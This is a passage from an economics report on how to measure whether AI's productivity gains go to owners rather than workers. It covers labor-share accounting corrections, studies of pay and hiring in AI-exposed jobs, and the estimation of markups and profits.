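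By a rough calculation, $650 billion of spending means at least $520 billion of replacement if the equipment lasts two years and at least $260 billion if it lasts seven. The possible error of $260 billion is about 1.1% of the Tax Foundation's $23.7 trillion of net income. It would change the net labor share by about three quarters of a percentage point, more than any of the recent revisions to the gross labor share. The true effect is smaller, since some of the equipment is abroad and some of the money buys buildings.

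Depreciation can't explain most of the recent fall in the labor share. The official share fell from about 54.5% in the third quarter of 2024 to 52.7% two years later. For the share net of depreciation to have stayed level, depreciation would have had to rise by 2.7 cents per dollar of output, or around $670 billion a year. That is more than the cloud companies' entire projected capital spending for 2026, and depreciation on equipment they already had doesn't count toward the increase.

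The net labor share can also mislead during an investment boom. Karabarbounis and Neiman show that it summarizes inequality between workers and owners well once an economy has settled down, but not while the economy is changing, because the share covers only one period's income. Owners who invest heavily may accept a low income for several years in return for a higher one later.

### Is the net share at a record low?

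On the Tax Foundation's measure, employees received about 69% of net income in the late 1940s, about 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% in the second quarter of 2026. DiSalvo and York call this a round trip and say labor's share has not reached an unprecedented level. Roberts (2026), in *Labour’s share*, a post on a Marxist economist's blog, replies that 68.3% is the lowest figure in their own series since 1948, so "record low" is only a slight exaggeration. Roberts also disputes deducting depreciation, because it is still part of what owners take from production. In the newsletter Platypus Economics, the economist Justin Wolfers deducted depreciation from a different gross series and got 64.3%, also low by historical standards.

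Whether the labor share has returned to its earlier level depends on how proprietors' income is counted. That income was about 18% of net income in the 1940s, when there were many more farmers, and is 9.1% now. As farmers took jobs, their earnings began to count as employee compensation. The comparison of 69% with 68.3% does not count any of their earlier farm income as pay.

| Part of proprietors' income treated as pay | Labor share, late 1940s | Labor share, 2026 |
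|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| All | 87% | 77.4% |

DiSalvo and York themselves say recent research suggests this income is mostly pay. If so, labor's share of net income is about 7 to 10 points lower than in the late 1940s, rather than back near that level.

The comparison with 2000 is cleaner because proprietors' share of net income has changed little since the late 1980s. Clear capital income rose from 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6% in 2026, a difference of about $1.3 trillion a year at current incomes. These figures come from the Tax Foundation's own breakdown and are the strongest evidence against its argument. The shift toward owners is real on a net basis, but most of it has nothing to do with generative AI, since the largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

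### Tariffs in the denominator

Taxes on production and imports include sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs. They count toward the value of output because sellers collect them through prices, but neither workers nor owners keep the money. If new tariffs add a cent to each dollar of income, the gross labor share falls by half a point, as it did with depreciation.

In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, calls a falling labor share the surest sign that AI agents are replacing workers. Prakken removed taxes that include customs duties from the denominator of the labor share for private nonfarm business and found no fall between November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. The official series fell over that period, so higher customs duties could have made it look as if AI was replacing workers.

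The correction for production taxes changes the trend much less in other periods. Prakken's own series falls from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that production taxes had taken a roughly constant share of US value added since 1975, so leaving them out raises the labor share without changing the long decline. Prakken's data also end just before the steepest recent drop, when the official share fell from about 54.0% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7% in the third. For production taxes alone to explain that drop, they would have had to rise by about 2.2% of the sector's output in six months, or about a quarter of the revenue they now raise. An increase that large is unlikely, but checking would require the latest tax receipts.

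### The self-employed and pass-through businesses

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees, which gives odd results for high earners. If employees average $40 an hour, a law partner who works 2,500 hours and earns $1 million counts as having $100,000 of pay and $900,000 of capital income. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method counted under 20% of what proprietors earned as a return on capital in 1990, and that it now counts roughly 50% that way.

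That drift changes the trend. Proprietors' income is 6.7% of gross income, and the Bureau's sector produces about three quarters of output, so moving 30% of proprietors' income from labor to capital lowers the published labor share by roughly 2.6 points. Some of the reclassified income may really be capital income, since a partner in an investment fund may well have money in it. It is harder to justify counting the law partner's $900,000 as capital income.

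Many such partners belong to a pass-through business, a firm whose owners pay personal income tax on its profits. The main kinds are partnerships and S corporations. An ordinary company, or C corporation, pays corporate tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on dividends. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) calculates the tax on $100 for an owner-manager in the top tax bracket in 2017. The table shows the results.

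| Type of firm | If the owner takes it as wages | If the owner takes it as profit |
|---|---|---|
| C corporation | $43.40 | $50.47 |
| S corporation | $43.40 | $39.60 |

The C corporation's owner saved about $7 by labeling the money as wages, and the S corporation's owner saved $3.80 by labeling it as profit. S corporations have to pay their owner-managers a "reasonable" wage, but the tax authorities rarely challenge the figure. Switching from a C corporation to an S corporation can therefore lower the labor share while the same person does the same work for the same money.

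Smith and colleagues tested this on 183,000 firms that switched from C to S corporations between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, reported payments to labor fell by 2.29% of sales and reported profits rose by the same amount. Only firms with sales above $100 million showed no such change. Applying the results for each size group to all S corporations implies that $99 billion of their 2017 profits was owners' pay.

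The second correction accounts for law firms, consultancies and other labor-intensive businesses that organized as partnerships after the Tax Reform Act of 1986 made that attractive. The official accounts exclude partnerships from the corporate sector, so the firms that remained had lower labor shares on average. With both corrections, the corporate labor share fell from 62.9% in 1978 to 59.5% in 2017. The uncorrected figure for 2017 is 57.9%, so the corrections remove about a third of the decline. Under other reasonable assumptions, the fraction is between 27% and 40%.

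In the corrected series, all of the remaining decline in the labor share came after the early 2000s. Writing in econjared, Jared Bernstein accepts the correction but argues that the decline still reflects workers' loss of bargaining power. He adds that the relabeled income goes mostly to top earners. Counting a hedge fund manager's profit as pay raises the labor share, but it doesn't show that gains are widely shared among workers.

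Smith and colleagues' data end in 2017, and that year's tax law changed the incentives by cutting the corporate rate to 21% and the top rate on wages to 37%. The same calculation for a C corporation now gives $39.80 of tax on profit and $40.80 on wages, so owners who used to prefer wages have a slight reason to prefer profit. S corporation owners may also qualify for a deduction on business income, which gives them more reason to report profit. The fraction of the fall since 2022 that is relabeling could therefore be higher or lower than a third, and finding out would take newer tax records.

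### Software and research as investment

Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods and pays its workers $60, including $10 for programmers who write software for the firm's own use. Before 1999, the national accounts treated this software as a running cost, and the firm's labor share was 60%. The BEA now counts it as a $10 investment, which raises output to $110 without changing the firm's cash. The extra $10 counts as capital income, so the labor share falls to 54.5%. If the firm's older software loses $10 of value during the year, income net of that loss is still $100 and the net labor share is still 60%.

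The BEA made this change for software in 1999 and for research and development in 2013, and it revised earlier years to match. In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2019) recalculated the labor share with the change reversed. These intangible assets, which also include films and books, grew from 8% of US investment in 1947 to 27% in 2017. Under current rules, their measure of the labor share falls from 54.2% to 51.0% over those years. Under the old rules, it has no trend. Research accounts for the decline before the 1980s and software for the decline since. They reached the same conclusion from 90 years of data in the version that *Econometrica* published in 2020.

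If that is right, the long fall in the gross share comes entirely from bookkeeping. But software lasts for years, so it is hard to argue that the old rules described it better. Assigning its whole value to owners is more doubtful. Founders and engineers often hold shares in what they build, and still owned 36% of the most successful start-ups on average in a 2018 survey cited by Koh and colleagues. If part of the income from software belongs to these employees, the labor share has fallen less than the official accounts imply.

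Smith and colleagues read the same evidence differently. They argue that the treatment of software and research flattens the decline in the labor share before 2000 but leaves a substantial decline afterward. Fitting a straight line to seventy years of data is a weak test for a drop near the end, although Koh and colleagues also found no trend for corporations between 1975 and 2010. Both groups doubt the earlier decline, so an indicator of AI capture should not use it as a baseline trend that AI might continue.

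AI could also distort this part of the accounts in the other direction. The BEA values in-house software mainly at its production cost. If AI lets the firm in the example write the same software with half the programmers, and the AI costs almost nothing, wages fall to $55 and the recorded investment falls to $5. Output is then $105, and the owners' recorded income is still $50, even though they have saved $5 and own the same software. The labor share falls from 54.5% to 52.4%. It would fall to 50% if the accounts still valued the software at $10, so slightly more than half of the drop goes unrecorded.

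### Pay in stock

Companies often pay skilled employees partly in shares or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. In Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes figures on US manufacturing from the study *Human Capitalists*. Stock made up 36% of skilled employees' pay between 2010 and 2019. Counting it along with cash wages reduces the decline in manufacturing's labor share since the 1980s by 32%. Highly skilled workers' share fell from 17% to 11% when only wages were counted, but barely fell when stock was included.

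The official series needs a smaller correction than that, because the study starts from wages without any stock, while the national accounts already include some stock pay. According to Koh and colleagues, the BEA tries to count the gains on ordinary options as pay when employees exercise them, but it leaves out "incentive" options, whose gains the tax code treats as capital gains.

The timing of stock option pay can also distort the labor share. An option that an engineer receives in one year may count as pay five years later, at a value that depends on the share price at that time. A stock market boom can therefore raise recorded pay and hold up the labor share while owners gain even more. The dot-com boom, then at its peak, probably raised the 63.9% figure for early 2000, the usual starting point for measuring the decline. An AI boom in share prices could also hide some capture until prices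 fall or employees have exercised most of their options.

### Adding the corrections together

The corrections for the Bureau's treatment of the self-employed, for pass-through businesses, and for stock pay each seem to remove about a third of the decline. These thirds can't be added together, because the first estimate covers nonfarm business up to the early 2010s, the second covers corporations from 1978 to 2017, and the last covers wages in manufacturing. The corrections also overlap. A law partner's income appears in both the self-employment and pass-through corrections. Software appears in both the depreciation and intangible investment corrections, and the engineers who wrote it may hold stock, which the stock pay correction counts.

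Later evidence doesn't support the claim in the Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* that depreciation and self-employment entirely explain the decline. The Tax Foundation's figures deduct depreciation and don't use the Bureau's estimate for the self-employed, and they still show owners gaining 5.6 points since 2000.

For AI, the most relevant corrections are those that have changed since 2022. Taxes on imports have changed, and depreciation probably has too, because of spending on data centers. The BEA's rules on software have not changed, though firms may be buying more of it. Researchers won't know the effects of relabeled wages and stock pay until they get newer tax data. It is reasonable to track the official share alongside a version that excludes depreciation and production taxes. A fall in both would be much better evidence of capture than a fall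 in the official share alone.

### Profits that companies keep

ITIF's objection is about who benefits from profits rather than how to measure them. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, corporate profits after tax rose 113% and wages and salaries 68%. Dividends and interest payments together rose only 52%, while the profits that companies kept rose 168%. ITIF concludes that most of the growth in profits went into investment, and that the figures don't show shareholders pulling ahead of workers.

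Shareholders own the profits that a company keeps. Take a company worth $1,000, with 100 shares, that earns another $100. If it pays out the $100, each share is worth $10 and its owner has $1 in cash. If it keeps the money and invests it sensibly, each share is worth about $11. The owner is equally well off and can sell the share to get the cash. Smith and colleagues note that retaining earnings delays the tax on dividends, which gives owners of C corporations a reason to prefer it. Companies can also use the money to buy back their own shares, which the national accounts don't record as a dividend. ITIF's 52% also includes interest, which goes to lenders rather than shareholders.

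The argument is stronger as a claim about the future. Retained profits can fund equipment that makes workers more productive and eventually raises their pay, whereas shareholders may spend dividends on consumption. With AI, any such raise depends on whether the new equipment helps workers or replaces them, and ITIF's figures can't show which. Until pay at the companies making these investments starts to catch up, it is safer to count retained profits as owners' income.

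## Pay at firms and in occupations that use AI

Across the US economy, productivity rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation (wages and benefits per hour, adjusted for consumer prices) rose 0.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The difference of 1.7 percentage points isn't necessarily the part of the gain that workers didn't get, because its size depends on which prices and whose pay go into the calculation.

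### Which prices, and whose pay

Hourly pay rose 4.2% before adjusting for prices. Output prices rose faster than consumer prices over the year, so adjusting for output prices instead reduces the pay increase to about 0.1% and widens the gap to 2.3 points. For most of the past half century, consumer prices rose faster, so adjusting for output prices narrowed the gap. Adjusting for consumer prices shows what workers can buy with their pay, but adjusting for output prices is a better guide to capture by employers because it compares pay with the money employers take in.

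The Bureau divides all compensation by all hours, so its figure is an average. Suppose five people earn $20, $25, $30, $35 and $90 an hour, and the last one gets a raise to $100. The average rises 5%, from $40 to $42, but the median, the pay of the person in the middle, stays at $30. If AI mostly raises the pay of a few engineers and executives, the official gap could close while most people's pay did not change.

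Economists have long disagreed about what the gap between productivity and typical pay means. Bivens and Zipperer, in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), blame sluggish pay growth on workers' loss of bargaining power, through the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, and think technology had little to do with it. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, in *Productivity and Pay* (2017), accept that typical pay has fallen behind productivity. But they found that between 1973 and 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 extra point of growth in median and average pay. They argue that productivity growth kept pushing pay up while other factors held it down.

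These positions are more compatible than they sound, and both imply that a gap which opened decades ago isn't evidence about AI. A better warning would be if pay began to respond less to productivity. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. If the old relationship still holds, the extra 0.8 points should have added 0.6 to 0.8 points a year to typical pay growth. Testing that takes several years of data on median pay, which the quarterly release doesn't include.

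The gap between productivity and pay is even harder to interpret for a single industry. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year, yet manufacturing workers' real hourly compensation rose 1.7%, more than twice the average. Employers pay what it takes to hire and keep people, which depends largely on what other employers offer. Pay should roughly follow productivity across the whole economy, but there is no reason for one firm's pay to follow its own productivity closely.

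### How firms usually split a gain

Many firms raise pay somewhat when they do well, perhaps to keep experienced staff or because the staff bargain for it. The rent-sharing elasticity measures this as the percentage rise in pay for each 1% rise in a firm's value added per worker. Value added is the money available to pay workers and owners.

Take a firm that earns $200,000 per worker and pays each of them $100,000. AI raises earnings per worker by 10%, to $220,000.

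| Rent-sharing elasticity | New pay | Workers' part of the extra $20,000 | Firm's labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 0% | 45.5% |
| 0.1 | $101,000 | 5% | 45.9% |
| 0.5 | $105,000 | 25% | 47.7% |
| 1 | $110,000 | 50% | 50% |

The share of a productivity gain that goes to workers equals the elasticity of pay with respect to productivity times the firm's initial labor share. The labor share stays constant only if that elasticity is 1.

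Wang and Young (2025), in *The Distributional Effects of Firm Demand Changes*, used the tax records of S corporations, which employ 27% of US workers, to measure how firms divide gains between workers and owners. These firms must assign all their profit to named shareholders every year, so the records show what each worker and owner received. To isolate gains unrelated to how a firm was run, they looked at changes in foreign demand. If one shoemaker exports to France and another to Japan, a rise in French demand for shoes helps only the first.

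The same increase in demand raised workers' income by 1% and owners' income by 9%. Owners received 83% of the extra income, twice their usual share of what these firms pay out. Wang and Young then looked at ordinary fluctuations in value added, which they could measure at almost every S corporation. Across the two methods, owners' income responded six to nine times as much as workers'. The percentage gains for workers in the top tenth of the income distribution were two to three times those of other workers.

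Workers bore a larger share of losses than they received of gains. When value added fell by 14%, workers bore 26% of the lost income, but they received only 10% of the gain when it rose by a similar amount. The main reason is that people lose their jobs in bad times, an effect the researchers could measure because they followed workers who left. Workers' share of the gain also shrank as the gain grew, so they may get a smaller share if AI's gains are large.

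Wang and Young chose events that affected one firm at a time and didn't make machines more useful relative to people. AI reaches many firms at once. If they all want more staff, they bid up pay by more than a single firm would, and if AI can do the work instead, they may not compete for workers at all. So the results are best used as a baseline. Owners kept about 90% of a large gain at these firms before AI had any part in it. An indicator that treated a 90% share as a sign of AI capture would wrongly flag the gains from an ordinary export order.

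### Chatbot users in Denmark

The most direct evidence on people who use AI comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They matched about 25,000 responses from late 2024 to official records of each person's monthly earnings and hours.

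Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in users' and non-users' pay within the same occupation after November 2022. Two years later, the two groups' pay had changed similarly, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on pay for daily users, for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or in any single occupation.

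At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Of all users, 85% put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than one in ten took longer breaks. If the workers' own estimates are right, employers seem to have received more or different work for the same pay, but Humlum and Vestergaard point out that people may overestimate how much time a chatbot saves.

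The study found no pay effect, but it can't distinguish firms that share none of the gains from firms that share as little as usual. Someone who saves one hour in eight and fills it with the same kind of work produces about 14% more. With a rent-sharing elasticity of 0.1, their pay would rise 1.4%, but the study can only rule out average effects above 2% for users. Most users saved less than one hour in eight, so their expected raise was smaller.

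Humlum and Vestergaard also couldn't show that owners gained. They could track pay and hours but not profits, because the Danish data on firms' finances ended in 2022. The extra work may have improved quality, or gone into checking what the chatbots wrote. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks workers described involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

Some economists doubt that the result applies elsewhere. In a ProMarket article, Makridis and Johnston point out that collective bargaining covers about 82% of Danish workers and about 12% of Americans, so Danish pay may be slower to react. Humlum and Vestergaard had already checked this and found no effect among software developers and marketers either, whose pay is set much more individually than teachers'. The article's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that comparing users with non-users in the same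 occupation misses anything that affects both groups. If chatbots made it easier to replace accountants, every accountant's pay might fall, and the comparison would still show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's best answer is that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings, but people are poor judges of the raise they would otherwise have had.

Only chatbot users who changed occupation did clearly better. Users were more likely to have made such a change, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. That difference isn't an estimate of the chatbots' effect, since people often change occupation for higher pay. There were also too few of these users to noticeably change the average.

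The records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common at work. The findings cover chatbots that helped with parts of a job and may not apply well to systems that do most of a job.

### Fewer young hires, much the same pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. The records don't show who uses AI, so the paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment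 in the sample grew.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers are hiring fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. The rate at which young workers leave those jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much as in the jobs AI affects least. Employment declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to hand over whole tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly work alongside it.

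Base pay has hardly moved. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, and starting pay for young hires shows no clear relationship with exposure. The researchers looked at these groups separately because average pay can mislead when hiring changes. For example, a firm has ten senior employees at $100,000 and four juniors at $50,000, and its value added is $2 million. Two juniors leave, AI takes over their work, and the firm doesn't replace them:

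| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay | $1.2 million | $1.1 million |
| Average pay | $85,700 | $91,700 |
| Labor share | 60% | 55% |

Average pay rises 7% although nobody has had a raise, and the owners have another $100,000, less the cost of the AI. The right measure of whether workers are gaining is therefore total pay compared with what the firm earns, rather than average pay.

Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions and stock, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that are most exposed to AI. The payroll study therefore doesn't show whether firms are cutting or raising those forms of pay.

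### Did AI cause the hiring slowdown?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, and their own checks give several reasons for caution, including the timing. Young workers' employment in these jobs rose sharply relative to that in the least exposed jobs early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 percentage points. Around 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after the gap had returned to its earlier level in late 2022, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked, so the end of the boom doesn't explain them well.

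Education is a bigger problem. AI-exposed jobs employ more graduates, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall for the most exposed group fell from 18 points to 9. In a different sample of firms it fell from 19 to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This adjustment may be right, because the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. It may also hide part of AI's effect, since language models are best at reproducing the knowledge students learn from books.

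The ADP sample is unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell about 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey it fell only about 2 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. For professional, information and financial firms, the two sources give similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. The slowdown therefore looks real in office industries, but the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

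Young people's share of employment also fell in Denmark, by about 0.6 percentage points between late 2022 and the end of 2024, but Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of the decline. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, in which case measuring adoption would miss the effect. The decline may also have other causes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that exposure to AI could be correlated with over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and exposure to tariffs.

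### Studies of exposed industries and firms

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how AI's gains are split. It uses records covering nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024 to compare industries whose jobs were more and less exposed to AI before the pandemic. Exposure varies between states even within an industry, because the same industry employs a different mix of people in each state. The oil industry in Texas, for instance, has a different proportion of programmers from the oil industry in Oklahoma, so AI should affect it differently.

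The ProMarket article reports that, by 2024, an industry with one standard deviation more exposure to AI had about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and 4.8% more total pay. If pay starts at 60% of output, workers receive about 29 cents of each extra dollar (0.6 × 4.8 / 10). Makridis and Johnston conclude that the other 71 cents went to profits. They say the labor share fell by five percentage points as a result, but their figures imply a fall from 60% to about 57%. The working paper's abstract gives a 7% rise in output instead, and with the same increase in pay, workers would get 41 cents.

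Most of the 29 cents is pay for additional employees. Output per worker rose by about 5.9% and pay per worker by about 0.9%, so people who already had jobs saw little of the gain. The implied elasticity of about 0.15 is not far from the value in the second row of the rent-sharing table.

The effects begin in 2021, before ChatGPT, which makes them hard to attribute to AI. Johnston and Makridis credit earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but 2021 seems early for such a large effect. The pandemic raised demand in many of the same industries, and the boom that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in exposed jobs also predates generative AI. The difference between kinds of AI is more persuasive evidence that AI had an effect. Employment rose about 4% where AI needs a person to work with it, but where AI can work alone, employment didn't change significantly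 and total pay fell slightly.

On pay alone, studies don't even agree about the direction:

- Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, found that after ChatGPT arrived, average pay at more exposed firms fell 4.5% relative to less exposed ones. Starting pay fell 6.3% for junior jobs and 5.9% for mid-level ones. According to IESE, where two of the three researchers work, an updated version with data into 2026 still shows pay falling in the most exposed industries.
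- *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports higher earnings in exposed occupations, with little change in unemployment.
- Dominski and Lee, in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), compared early 2026 with early 2023 in household survey data. Their earnings estimate is about half a percent in one version and slightly negative in another, both well within the margin of error.
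- Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review of the research, cite small positive effects on US wages in one study and lower advertised salaries for exposed jobs in a British one.

The fall in starting pay is hard to reconcile with the payroll records, which show no clear relationship between exposure and what young hires earn. Azar and colleagues measure how exposed a firm's jobs are, not whether the firm uses AI, and a firm's average starting pay can drop because it hires for lower-paid positions. I trust the payroll records more on base salaries, since they come from employers' own systems. But if Azar and colleagues are right, pay is already an early indicator that gains are being captured, and it can fall without layoffs because workers with fewer other job options are in a weaker position to ask for more.

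Fear of losing a job to AI may also hold down pay. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average US worker, whether or not they use generative AI, sees a 20% chance of losing their job to it within two years. Someone who believes that may not push for a raise. Pay could then lag even at firms that don't use AI, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect.

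### Payroll data as an early signal

Payroll records are detailed, and researchers can publish results from them within about two months. By comparison, Humlum and Vestergaard's results for December 2024 came out in March 2026. Household surveys are about as quick as payroll records, but they include too few young people in each occupation to give stable estimates.

ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm, and manufacturers and wholesalers are overrepresented among them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow only firms present in every month since January 2021, which leaves out startups, although they get similar results when they let firms enter and leave. If young programmers are moving to new five-person companies, the data would show those moves as job losses. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the researchers fill in what they can from the same person's other months.

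Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, both from a statistical model that adjusts for changes at each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison without the model, so it is not directly comparable with those figures. The simpler comparison showed a shortfall of 15% in July 2025, so the shortfall grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months, not the 6 points between 13% and 19%.

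Hiring of young people in exposed office jobs is a better early signal than pay, which is useful mainly as later confirmation. Employers can stop hiring in a month, but they rarely cut the pay of people they already employ. Johnston and Makridis found that pay began to rise a year after output and employment did. In the ADP data, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the hiring gap is large and the difference in base pay is still small. However, hiring slows for many reasons, so it will also produce more false alarms.

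ADP also anonymizes its clients, so researchers can't match a firm's payroll to its AI spending or profits. In these records, a firm that stopped hiring juniors because AI does their work looks the same as one that stopped because sales were weak.

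## Markups and profits

Economists use profit statistics and estimates of the markup to see what owners keep. The markup is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. If AI makes a product cheaper to produce and the price falls by less than the cost, the markup rises. An accurate markup would almost directly measure how much of the gain buyers are missing, but companies don't publish their marginal costs, and many don't know them.

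### Working out a markup from a firm's spending

In the 1980s the economist Robert Hall found a way to infer a firm's markup from what it spends on inputs. The method, called the production approach, assumes that the firm makes its output as cheaply as it can and takes the prices of its inputs as given. It needs no information about customers or competitors. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that has followed.

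Take an input that the firm can adjust at once, such as the hours of temporary staff. If one more hour costs $30 and yields 3 more units, each extra unit costs $10. A firm that could make those units more cheaply with some other input would use that instead, so $10 is its marginal cost. With W for the price of the input, X for the amount used, Y for output and λ for marginal cost,

W = λ × (extra output from one more unit of X)

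Now multiply both sides by X and divide by revenue, PY:

WX / PY = (λ / P) × (extra output from one more unit of X) × (X / Y)

The left side is the share of revenue that the firm spends on the input, s. The first term on the right, λ/P, is one divided by the markup, μ. The remaining terms make up the output elasticity, γ, which is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input and changes nothing else. So s = γ/μ, or

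μ = γ / s

If 1% more labor raises output by 0.33% (an elasticity of 0.33) and pay takes 30% of revenue, the markup is 0.33 / 0.30 = 1.10, so the price is 10% above marginal cost. Researchers can take the revenue share directly from firms' accounts, but they have to estimate the elasticity from how output and inputs varied across many firms and years. That estimate is the source of most of the method's problems.

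### How automation can look like a price increase

Suppose this firm automates. People now do fewer of the tasks, so 1% more labor adds only 0.27% to output, and pay falls to 24.5% of revenue. The markup is 0.27 / 0.245 = 1.10, the same as before. An analyst who sees the drop in pay but keeps the old elasticity of 0.33 gets 0.33 / 0.245 = 1.35, and wrongly reports that the price has risen from 10% to 35% above marginal cost.

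Markup estimates can mistake automation for a rise in markups. The simplest model of production, known as Cobb-Douglas, gives every firm in an industry the same fixed elasticity. If half the firms automate and researchers estimate a single value of about 0.30 for all of them, the automated firms appear to have a markup of 1.22 and the others 1.00, although every firm still charges 10% over marginal cost, a markup of 1.10. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't, the usual way to isolate AI's effect, would then show a difference in markups that doesn't exist.

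The firm probably also buys more from other companies after it automates, including AI services. Suppose that before automation, purchased inputs had an elasticity of 0.44 and took 40% of revenue, and that afterward they have an elasticity of 0.50 and take 45.5%.

| | Labor | Purchased inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Markup before automation | 0.33 / 0.30 = 1.10 | 0.44 / 0.40 = 1.10 |
| Markup after, with the new elasticity | 0.27 / 0.245 = 1.10 | 0.50 / 0.455 = 1.10 |
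| Markup after, with the old elasticity | 0.33 / 0.245 = 1.35 | 0.44 / 0.455 = 0.97 |

In theory, any flexible input gives the same estimate of a firm's markup. But if their model is out of date, two analysts using different inputs could disagree about whether the firm is overcharging or selling below marginal cost. A large gap between the estimates is therefore a useful warning that something other than pricing has changed. Such gaps are common. Fernald and colleagues cite work by Raval on US manufacturing, in which markups based on labor nearly doubled between 1970 and 2010 while markups based on materials fell by half. In Chile and Colombia, labor-based markups fell and materials-based markups rose.

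Employers' power over pay can cause the same kind of gap. If a firm has to raise everybody's wage to attract one more worker, that worker costs the firm more than the wage, say 10% more. The formula then gives a markup of 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.21. This is only partly an error in an indicator of capture, because the owners do gain, though from workers rather than buyers. If fear of losing a job to AI holds pay down, as Hartley and colleagues' survey suggests it might, a labor-based markup could rise for that reason alone.

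Utamaru (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Production Functions Invariant to Productivity Dynamics*, identifies a further problem with estimating markups when firms adopt any new technology. Standard estimates assume that a firm's productivity next year depends only on its productivity this year and on chance, which doesn't hold for a firm that has just adopted AI. In Utamaru's simulations, similar violations of this assumption made the estimated elasticity of materials up to 63% too high, which inflates the markup. Across 502 Japanese manufacturing industries, the median markup was 0.93 using a method without the assumption and 1.03 using the standard method. A median below 1 would mean that firms in most of these industries sell below marginal cost, which is hard to believe, so the new method may have errors of its own.

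### High markups without profit

Even a correct markup doesn't show what owners earn, because a price above marginal cost may only be paying for fixed costs. The link between the two runs through returns to scale, the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of every input. For a firm that minimizes its costs, this equals average cost divided by marginal cost. A firm's total cost as a fraction of its revenue is average cost divided by price. Dividing top and bottom by marginal cost gives

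returns to scale / markup = 1 − profit share

where the profit share is profit as a fraction of revenue. Suppose a software company sells a million subscriptions at $15 each. Serving each customer costs $10, and maintaining the software costs $5 million a year however many people use it. The markup is 1.5. Average cost is also $15, so returns to scale are 1.5 and the profit share is 1 − 1.5/1.5 = 0. The company charges 50% over marginal cost and earns nothing. AI developers that price well above the cost of answering a query and still lose money are in a similar position.

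If the number of customers doubles, revenue is $30 million and costs are $25 million. The markup hasn't changed, but profit is now 16.7% of revenue, because average cost has fallen to $12.50 and returns to scale have fallen to 1.25. So profits can rise without a change in pricing power, and markups can also rise while profits stay the same.

Profit here means economic profit, which is what remains after subtracting the cost of capital. Published profits don't subtract the cost of shareholders' capital. If a company has $1,000 of shareholders' money, a 10% cost of capital and a reported profit of $120, its economic profit is $20.

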